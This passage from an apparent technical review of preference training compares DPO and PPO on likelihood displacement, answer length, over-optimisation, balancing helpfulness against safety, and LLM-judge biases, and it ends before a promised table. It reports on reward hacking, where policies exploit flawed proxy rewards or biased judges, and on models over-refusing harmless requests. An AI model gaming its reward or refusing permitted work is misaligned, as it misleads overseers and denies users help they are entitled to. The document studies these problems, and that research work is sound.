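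Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest test, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
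|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

A shift from one form of "yes" to another is harmless. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes", which means the opposite of both.

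The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which scores each word by multiplying that word's vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The direction is then (−1, 2). A step that way changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share has largely cancelled out, so "Yes" gains the most. (The example keeps the word vectors fixed, although training changes them too.)

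For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the chosen and rejected answers were. They trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different level of similarity. The higher the similarity score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. In the least similar group, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

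This had serious effects when two chat models were trained to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of the less preferred refusal, and much of that probability shifted to compliant answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

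The team tried three repairs:

- **Keep only dissimilar pairs.** Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates the most. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates dropped again. The cost is at least 85% of the data.
- **Add an SFT term.** An extra loss that raises the chosen answer's probability directly also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.
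- **Use more varied answers.** Pairs written by a range of models and labelled by people caused no displacement, though they cost more to collect.

Other repairs change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO's loss derives. In its tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, some chosen answers lost probability in the first training pass. Of these, 99.99% kept losing it in the second pass with DPO, compared with 10.91% with the new loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding an SFT term largely suppressed the fall in chosen answers' probability under length-normalised DPO.

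A drop in the probability of the chosen answers isn't always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio of policy to reference on those answers is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In their runs, win rates at first improved as the chosen answers lost probability, and fell only later. Viano and colleagues also note that when both answers in a pair are poor, the policy should make both less likely.

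The risk is greatest when few answers are acceptable. A chat prompt has many good answers that could take up the lost probability, but a mathematics problem has few correct ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with earlier reports that DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Refusals carry a similar risk because most alternatives to a refusal comply with the request.

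### Why answers grow longer

Excessive length is often the first problem to appear, because labellers and judges tend to favour longer answers. It occurs under both kinds of training. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* added an average of 86 words per answer while losing 43 points of accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues cite work in which DPO's answers kept getting longer after their win rate had stopped improving.

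Rafailov and colleagues measured how far DPO relies on length by testing how well an answer's length predicts its log-ratio. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and also a better predictor under a tight KL constraint. They suggest that a policy learns the simplest feature first when its capacity is limited or the constraint is tight. A strong KL penalty may therefore limit overall drift while leaving length as a larger part of what the policy learns.

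One correction subtracts a fixed penalty per token in the shared objective. In DPO's derivation, this penalty becomes a term that adds to the chosen answer's margin for every token by which it is longer than the rejected one. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a chosen answer 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0, so the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38 and the policy learns less about length from it. When Rafailov and colleagues tried length regularisation on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it improved length-adjusted win rates, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. The model also did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence.

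Correcting for length therefore removes one shortcut but leaves others. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that PPO and DPO both amplify a trait that merely accompanies better answers, because a label records which answer was preferred but not why.

### What the remedies cost

**A KL penalty** may offer little benefit over early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that, in their PPO runs, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, which only leveled off earlier. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. A penalty strong enough to keep the gold reward from declining can also prevent useful learning, and the right strength varies with the reward model and the task.

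**Early stopping** saves computation, but the developer has to know when to stop. The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* should have ended near step 240, and nothing in its proxy score showed this. Finding the stopping point requires paying for independent scores throughout the run, from people or from a model not used in training.

**Reward ensembles** score each answer with several reward models and discount the score when the models disagree. In the example with three answers, a second reward model might give the rare answer 0.25 instead of 0.64, and using the lower score would remove that answer's lead. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier work found that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, but an error that all the models share will remain. Each extra model also has to score every sampled answer.

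Training can also be too cautious. Robust optimisation trains the policy for the worst case among reward functions close to the estimated one. In tests reported in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard version reached a lower peak gold reward than plain PPO.

**Fresh labels** deal with the cause more directly, because the reward model is trained on answers the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward. With the earlier values of b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds add about 1.2. Each further doubling adds the same amount but takes twice as many new rounds of labelling as the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which may be optimistic. *Reward Hacking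 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

Reward models that reason before judging don't reliably solve the problem either. According to the same survey, they did better on validation tasks than models that give only a verdict, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used the reward models to train a policy.

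### Which failure is easier to see?

PPO's failures are probably easier to notice than DPO's. PPO generates new answers at every step, so a developer can read them, measure their length or have an independent model score them. The training reward is still misleading, because it keeps rising as the answers get worse.

Offline DPO gives the developer no such answers to inspect, and its usual statistics help little. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship, among models of the same size, between win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs ranked correctly. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a DPO variant and found that the one that ranked pairs more accurately wrote worse answers. A fall in the chosen answer's log-ratio is easy to record but may be harmless.

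Every 50 steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the KL divergence and checks how often the proxy reward model and a gold model agree on pairs of the policy's latest answers. If agreement falls while the proxy reward rises, the reward model is becoming less accurate on the policy's current answers. A DPO developer could run a similar check by sampling answers at each checkpoint and comparing the implicit reward's rankings with a gold model's.

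To compare the two methods, researchers could train both from the same SFT model on the same labels and save frequent checkpoints. People would judge each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. Refusals and correct solutions would be counted separately, because an average win rate could hide a collapse in either. Researchers should then measure the delay between the true peak in quality and the first sign of a problem in the statistics developers normally watch. They should measure this delay in training time rather than KL divergence, since the same KL divergence can mean very different things under PPO and DPO.

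## Combining helpfulness, safety and instruction following

Preference training has to make a model helpful, safe and obedient to instructions, but on some requests these aims conflict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which battery, wiring and current will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Full figures would be the most helpful answer for someone preparing a firework display, but they would also help someone building a weapon, so the safest answer gives no figures.

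o3, an OpenAI model trained either to comply or to refuse, answered this request in full. When the user asked for the same information in a message that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", it refused in one sentence. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained by a newer method, withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. The user had also asked for a concise answer, and GPT-5's list of alternatives was not concise, so instruction following suffered a little.

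### Counting two kinds of error

A model over-refuses when it declines requests it should answer, and complies unsafely when it produces content that the developer's policy forbids. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. For over-refusal, they used 198 prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" For unsafe compliance, they sampled five answers to each of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat and counted the answers with disallowed content.

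A model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer, so developers also need to measure how often a model answers acceptable requests. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of answers free of disallowed content and the share of acceptable requests answered. A model that scores 100% on one and 50% on the other gets 67%, and a model that refuses everything gets zero.

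Measured safety rates depend heavily on the classifier. Mu and colleagues ran three automated classifiers on the same answers from a model with no safety training. One classified 69% of them as free of disallowed content, another 74% and the third 86%. Rates from papers that use different classifiers are therefore hard to compare.

Neither rate measures how useful a safe answer is. Yuan and colleagues grade helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer) and leave unsafe answers out of the average. Excluding them keeps dangerous detail from raising the score, but two models' averages can then cover different prompts.

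### Four places to combine the aims

| Place | What the developer chooses | Available to plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | How many prompts or pairs serve each aim | Yes |
| Label | The rule or weights that decide which answer wins | Yes |
| Reward | The formula that turns several scores into one | No |
| Constraint | A limit on one score while training maximises another | No |

PPO can use all four, but plain DPO can use only the data mixture and the label, because the only information its loss contains about a pair is which answer won. A developer may compute the winner from several scores, but the loss does not include those scores.

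The data mixture is the simplest control to adjust. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But the mixture doesn't specify what the model should do when helpfulness and safety both apply to the same prompt.

### One label for two aims

Suppose a judge scores two answers to the pyrotechnics question from 1 to 5. The full answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and a partial answer gets 3 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. A developer who averages each answer's scores to produce a preference label, as UltraFeedback's users often do, has to choose how to weight helpfulness and safety.

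| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer | Partial answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 | Partial |
| 0.59 | 3.77 | 3.82 | Partial |
| 0.61 | 3.83 | 3.78 | Full |
| 0.80 | 4.40 | 3.40 | Full |

Moving the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 barely changes the totals but reverses the label. At the start of training, DPO pushes the policy towards the full answer as hard as it would have pushed towards the partial one. If PPO used the totals as rewards, the full answer's total minus the partial answer's would go from −0.05 to +0.05, and neither answer would gain much. Labels from many people can preserve some information about how close the totals are, because people who weigh the aims differently will disagree on close cases.

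Changing the weight given to each aim also takes more work when the preference labels already reflect those weights. A DPO developer has to relabel the pairs and train again, while a PPO developer with a separate reward model for each aim can keep those models and retrain only the policy.

People seem to find it harder to give one overall preference than to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods with crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*. Labellers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall ones. To give an overall preference, a labeller also has to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and safety.

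A fixed rule can combine helpfulness and safety preferences into one label. Xu and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' SafeRLHF dataset, which has separate helpfulness and safety preferences for each pair of answers and marks each answer safe or unsafe. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They trained Llama 2 7B on the merged labels and scored the results with Dai and colleagues' evaluation models. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released by Dai and colleagues.

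| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
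| PPO from the Alpaca model | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on the safe answers | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Dropping pairs of two unsafe answers improved both measures. In such a pair, the less harmful answer is labelled as preferred, so DPO trains the model to make an unsafe answer more likely. The less harmful answer is probably often the less helpful one too, which would explain the 4-point rise in helpfulness.

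Dropping pairs of two safe answers raised the safety rate by another 15 percentage points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5 points. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, only these pairs rewarded helpfulness, and they included any comparisons between a bare refusal and a safe answer with some useful content. Every remaining pair compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the labels no longer favoured a useful safe answer over a refusal.

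The paper's main results, 95.8% for DPO and 99.5% for PPO, come from different starting models, and the DPO run had the extra SFT. With the same extra SFT, PPO's lead is larger. PPO was then more helpful than the best DPO run and safer than every DPO run except the iterative one. However, humans did not judge these answers. Xu and colleagues also merged the helpfulness and safety preferences before training, so PPO's reward model presumably learned from the same kind of combined label as DPO. If so, PPO's advantage came from how it used the labels, and the experiment can't show whether keeping helpfulness and safety separate in the reward works better.

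### Two reward models

Meta gave its chat model one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a single reward model would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as choose the better answer, and the tension between the two aims might confuse it. Labellers followed separate guidelines for each aim and, for the safety data, also marked which answers were safe. Meta excluded pairs in which labellers preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, labellers preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one. Xu and colleagues' two filters would therefore leave less than a fifth of a dataset like this.

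The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that labellers preferred. Clear pairs are those in which labellers called one answer "significantly better".

| Reward model | All safety pairs | Clear safety pairs | All helpfulness pairs | Clear helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

The safety model was inaccurate on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model was nearly as accurate on safety as the safety model. The helpfulness model was in effect a mixed model, because its training data included some safety pairs. A separate safety model seems to improve accuracy only modestly, although the gain is larger on pairs where one response is clearly better, and mistakes on those pairs matter most. Having two scores also lets the developer decide how to trade off helpfulness against safety.

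One way to combine helpfulness and safety scores is to add them with fixed weights, but a dangerous answer can then still get a high total if it is very helpful. Another is to use only the safety score when it falls below a threshold and the helpfulness score otherwise. This stops helpfulness from offsetting a low safety score, but it depends on the safety score being accurate near the threshold.

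Reward weights can also affect training stability. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds separate rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a main safety reward. Training became noticeably unstable when one of these added rewards had four times the weight of the others, while equal weights gave the best results on two safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure safety compliance, so the results don't show that equal weights best balance safety with helpfulness.

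### Safety as a constraint

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness preferences and a cost model on the safety preferences. The cost model needs a meaningful zero, because a limit has to apply to the cost itself, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only differences. They therefore add a second term to its loss:

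loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s · C(answer))

The sum runs over both answers, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The second term pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The policy then has to solve:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and a larger d makes the limit stricter. PPO handles this by maximising R − λC. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a weight on safety that changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update as:

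log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

Here α is a learning rate. If α = 0.1, λ = 1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, λ falls to about 0.82 and training gives more weight to helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B for three rounds. After each round they collected new labels, and from the second round they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

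They also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive method. This supports adjusting λ during training, but they tested no weights between 2 and 5. If λ settles at some value, a fixed weight near that value might do about as well. The adaptive method would then save the developer from searching for a good weight but wouldn't give a better final trade-off.

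The constraint relies on the cost model, whose final version correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. It also limits only the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to satisfy the limit but found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires it to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

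### Giving DPO a second score

Multi-objective DPO adds a reward for a second aim to DPO's loss. Suppose the total reward is w · r_h + (1 − w) · r_s, where r_h is helpfulness and r_s is safety. For any pair, DPO's derivation makes the gap in total reward equal to β times the log-ratio gap, which gives:

w · Δr_h + (1 − w) · Δr_s = β · Δ

Each Δr is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and Δ is the difference between their log-ratios. If the labels record helpfulness only, the Bradley–Terry model needs Δr_h. Solving for it and inserting the result into the usual loss gives:

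loss = −log σ([β · Δ − (1 − w) · Δr_s] / w)

A safety model trained beforehand supplies the safety gap, Δr_s. Suppose 73% of labellers find the full pyrotechnics answer more helpful than the partial one, which implies a helpfulness gap of 1, and the safety model scores the full answer 2 lower. With equal weights, the total gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The loss is lowest when the partial answer's implicit reward is 0.5 higher, so the policy shifts towards the partial answer even though most labels favour the full one. Ordinary DPO on the same labels would make the full answer's implicit reward 1 higher.

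The developer still avoids sampling during training but now needs a reward model for every aim except one. Changing w requires a new training run but no new labels. The safety model also scores only the answers in the dataset, so it can't penalise new kinds of unsafe answers that the policy starts producing later.

Other methods add constraints to direct training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes SafeDPO as solving the safety-constrained problem with supervised learning. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Its updates have a closed form, and Agnihotri applied it to models with billions of parameters. The restriction to mixtures and labels therefore applies to plain DPO but not to every method that trains directly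 on preferences.

### Rules in place of safety labels

Human safety labels can build in mistakes that are slow to correct. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US helpline number, which is little use to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the labels with rules that an LLM checks during PPO:

1. Researchers break the policy into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgemental language".
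2. For each type of request, rules rank combinations of these statements. On a request that calls for refusal, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above disallowed content.
3. During training, an LLM estimates the probability that each statement is true of a new answer.
4. A weighted sum of these probabilities becomes the rule-based reward, which the team adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

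The team fits the weights on synthetic answers whose correct ranking it knows. The loss is zero only when the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's. If the helpfulness model gives disallowed content a score of 3 and a good refusal a score of 1, the rules must add at least 3 more to the refusal's reward than to the disallowed content's for the loss to be zero. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because each type of request has only about 20 weights. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the LLM's instructions.

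Mu and colleagues compared three large models trained with PPO. Team members judged the answers without seeing which model had written them.

| Training data and reward | No disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

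The rule-trained model has the best F1, but F1 gives an unnecessary refusal and an unsafe answer equal weight. By this measure, even the model with no safety training beats the one trained on human safety labels. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse would choose a different model. Training with rules led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than training with human labels, but more unsafe answers. On XSTest, the rule-trained model refused 0.5% of harmless requests, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on human labels. On the WildChat prompts, it produced disallowed content in about 4% of answers, compared with 0.2%.

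The rules also helped when the reward model was already too cautious. Adding them to a reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusals by 16%, and adding them to one trained on outdated safety labels improved safety and reduced over-refusals. The method works best where a developer can describe the right behaviour precisely, which would be harder for tact or good judgement.

### Rewarding safe partial help

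Mu and colleagues' policy still sorted requests into those to refuse and those to answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that instead trains models to explain a refusal or suggest a safer alternative. Yuan and colleagues built this approach into the reward used for GPT-5. One model scores an answer's safety s and another scores its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h · s. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering alternatives.

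The scores below are invented to show how multiplication differs from averaging.

| Answer to the pyrotechnics question | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Detailed answer with a mild violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

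Multiplying the scores gives zero reward to any answer whose safety score is zero, however helpful it is. Averaging them would rank the dangerous answer above the bare refusal if helpfulness had a slightly larger weight. The product also gives the refusal with alternatives five times the reward of the bare refusal. But it doesn't enforce safety strictly, since the mild violation in the last row gets the highest reward.

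In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one to either comply or refuse, and the other using the new method. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%. On malicious prompts, the new model's safe answers averaged more than a point higher for helpfulness on the automated grader's four-point scale, largely because the model gave explanations and alternatives instead of bare refusals.

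According to the automated grader, the method produced slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe. One would expect this from a reward that tolerates mild violations. The experiment also changed the SFT examples, which taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. It therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the examples.

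### Instructions that a program can check

Suppose a user asks for a warm apology to a customer, in no more than 80 words and without the word "refund". A program can count the words and search for "refund", but a human or LLM has to judge whether the apology is warm. If the user meant that the reply shouldn't offer money back at all, a human or LLM has to judge that too, because the writer could make the offer in other words.

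To label a pair of answers, a developer could prefer one that passes the checks over one that fails, and use the judge's preference when both pass. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of rule for safety. To compute a reward, the developer could multiply the judge's score by 1 if the answer passes every check and by 0 otherwise. Giving credit for each check separately would provide more guidance when most answers fail at least one. The checks alone are easy to exploit, since 80 words of nonsense would pass them.

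Lanchantin and colleagues combined the two kinds of scoring in one online DPO run. Each batch mixed math problems, whose answers a program checked, with chat prompts, whose responses a reward model scored. Both responses in a pair came from the same prompt and were scored by the same method, so the two rewards did not need to be on the same scale.

| Online DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
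|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

(GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.)

Training on mathematics and chat together kept almost all of the gain in mathematics and slightly improved the chat scores over chat training alone. When the two were trained in separate stages, chat training wiped out earlier gains in mathematics, but mathematics training after chat raised both chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores rose because the chat benchmarks include mathematics and coding questions.

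The chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts, while the joint run used 50,000 chat prompts and 100,000 mathematics problems. The joint run's better chat scores may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than from combining the tasks. Helpfulness and safety are harder to combine than chat and mathematics, because they can conflict on the same prompt. A correct solution to a mathematics problem doesn't make a chat answer worse, so the policy only has to learn both skills without forgetting either.

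### Comparing explicit rewards with labels

Dai and colleagues came close to comparing the two approaches in one experiment. They collected a single overall preference for each pair of answers from their first round, then trained a policy with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels and a constraint. This favours keeping the aims separate, but the single labels were also noisier, and only the constrained method had an adjustable weight on safety. A different weighting by the labellers might have given a safer model.

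A better test would start with separate human judgements of helpfulness and safety for the same answers, and train a reward model on each. In one set of PPO runs, the reward would be a weighted sum of the two scores. In the other, the developer would use the same weighted sum only to pick the winner of each pair of answers, then train a single reward model on those labels and run PPO against it. The judgements, prompts and algorithm would be the same, so the runs would differ only in whether the training signal included the size of the score difference between answers. Comparing plain DPO with multi-objective DPO would test the same question on a fixed set of answers.

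Each method would need to be run with several weights, because a single run gives only one point on its trade-off curve. People who hadn't labelled the training data would count over-refusals and unsafe answers and grade how useful the safe answers were. If explicit rewards handle trade-offs better, they should produce fewer over-refusals at every rate of unsafe answers, and the difference should be greatest on borderline requests, where a small change in weights can reverse the label. If the two curves coincided, the advantage of an explicit reward would be that developers could change the weights without relabelling.

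## How a judge's errors reach the trained model

Two LLM judges can agree with people equally often and still train very different policies. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out over many labels, but if a judge's mistakes mostly favour one kind of answer, the policy learns to write that kind of answer.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge matches their choices but flips 20% of the labels at random. A still ranks first, but with only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, and a developer needs roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

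A second judge adds 0.8 to the reward of the longer of two answers. The shorter answer is really better by 0.5, so people choose the longer one 38% of the time. The judge rates the longer one 0.3 higher and chooses it 57% of the time. With 100 of the judge's labels, the shorter answer still has about a one-in-20 chance of winning a majority. With 1,000 labels it has practically no chance, so collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

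Training then amplifies whichever ranking the labels give. The table uses the closed-form solution at β = 0.1 and assumes the reference model generates both answers equally often.

| Labels | Answer | Share of labels it wins | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Judge with random flips | A | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| People | Longer | 38% | 0.7% |
| Judge with length bias | Longer | 57% | 95% |

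The random flips barely change the best policy, while the length bias reverses it.

Random errors do more harm when labels are scarce. With one label per pair, DPO can only offset a wrong label with correct ones on similar pairs. Errors that look random across a dataset can be systematic within part of it. A judge might favour long answers to medical questions and short answers to coding questions, yet show no length bias on average. Running the same judge again removes only the errors that change from run to run.

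### What sways a judge

**Position** Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and allowed ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs, so Llama did worse than chance. Some of the inconsistency in the other two may come from randomness rather than a preference for one position.

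Stronger judges also struggle when the answers are similar. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where a single model had written all six candidate answers. Online training produces such comparisons because every answer comes from the current policy.

The harm from position bias depends on how the developer orders the answers. If the developer shuffles the order for each pair, the bias acts much like randomly flipped labels. If the newer policy's answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first answer gives the newer policy an advantage unrelated to quality.

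Hou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how an answer's length affected judges' preferences, holding constant other features such as the number of citations and the amount of unique content. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers to scientific questions, while the researchers who judged the same answers showed no significant preference for length. Skywork, the only one of the four LLM judges trained as a reward model, showed almost no preference either.

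*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even with verdicts averaged over both answer orders. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. The same judges reached a median of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs, so they could usually tell good answers from bad ones when appearances weren't misleading. The panel included some very small models, so its average probably understates what the best judges can do.

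To isolate a bias toward a feature such as formatting or a confident tone, researchers have to change that feature without changing the quality of the answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) starts from 500 human-labelled pairs for each bias and alters the answers to introduce the feature. For every bias except length, it leaves out pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a model to make some answers vaguer and others more concrete at about the same length. It tests jargon in a similar way.

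Confidence is hard to separate from detail, because a confident answer often contains more names and numbers. Citations are a measurable sign of authority. When an answer's citations were more diverse by one standard deviation, the researchers in Hou and colleagues' study were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. For the four LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources as the researchers could, the increase was between 5.2 and 7.5 points. But Skywork, one of the judges, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer when the number of citations rose by one standard deviation.

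**The judge's own style.** *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges' ratings of their own answers with the other judges' ratings of the same answers. On Arena-Hard, GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90%, while GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%, so self-preference is common but not universal. Because the baseline is other LLMs' ratings rather than people's, a judge would also appear to favour itself if the others undervalued its answers.

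### From a biased judge to a biased policy

A judge's bias doesn't necessarily carry over to the policy. The response pairs may rarely differ in the feature the judge favours, or the policy may be unable to produce more of that feature. Fewer studies follow the bias through training, but they find that it can reach the policy.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding less than 1% of data favouring particular formats significantly shifted a reward model towards those formats. Best-of-n selection, DPO and PPO could all easily exploit the resulting preference, especially when DPO and PPO trained online. This fits with the growing length of answers in Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs.

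Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs with a judge's verdicts and with human choices, then used DPO to train small policies on each set. They also tried a third set of labels from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human choice from the judge's internal activations. The table shows the policies' accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

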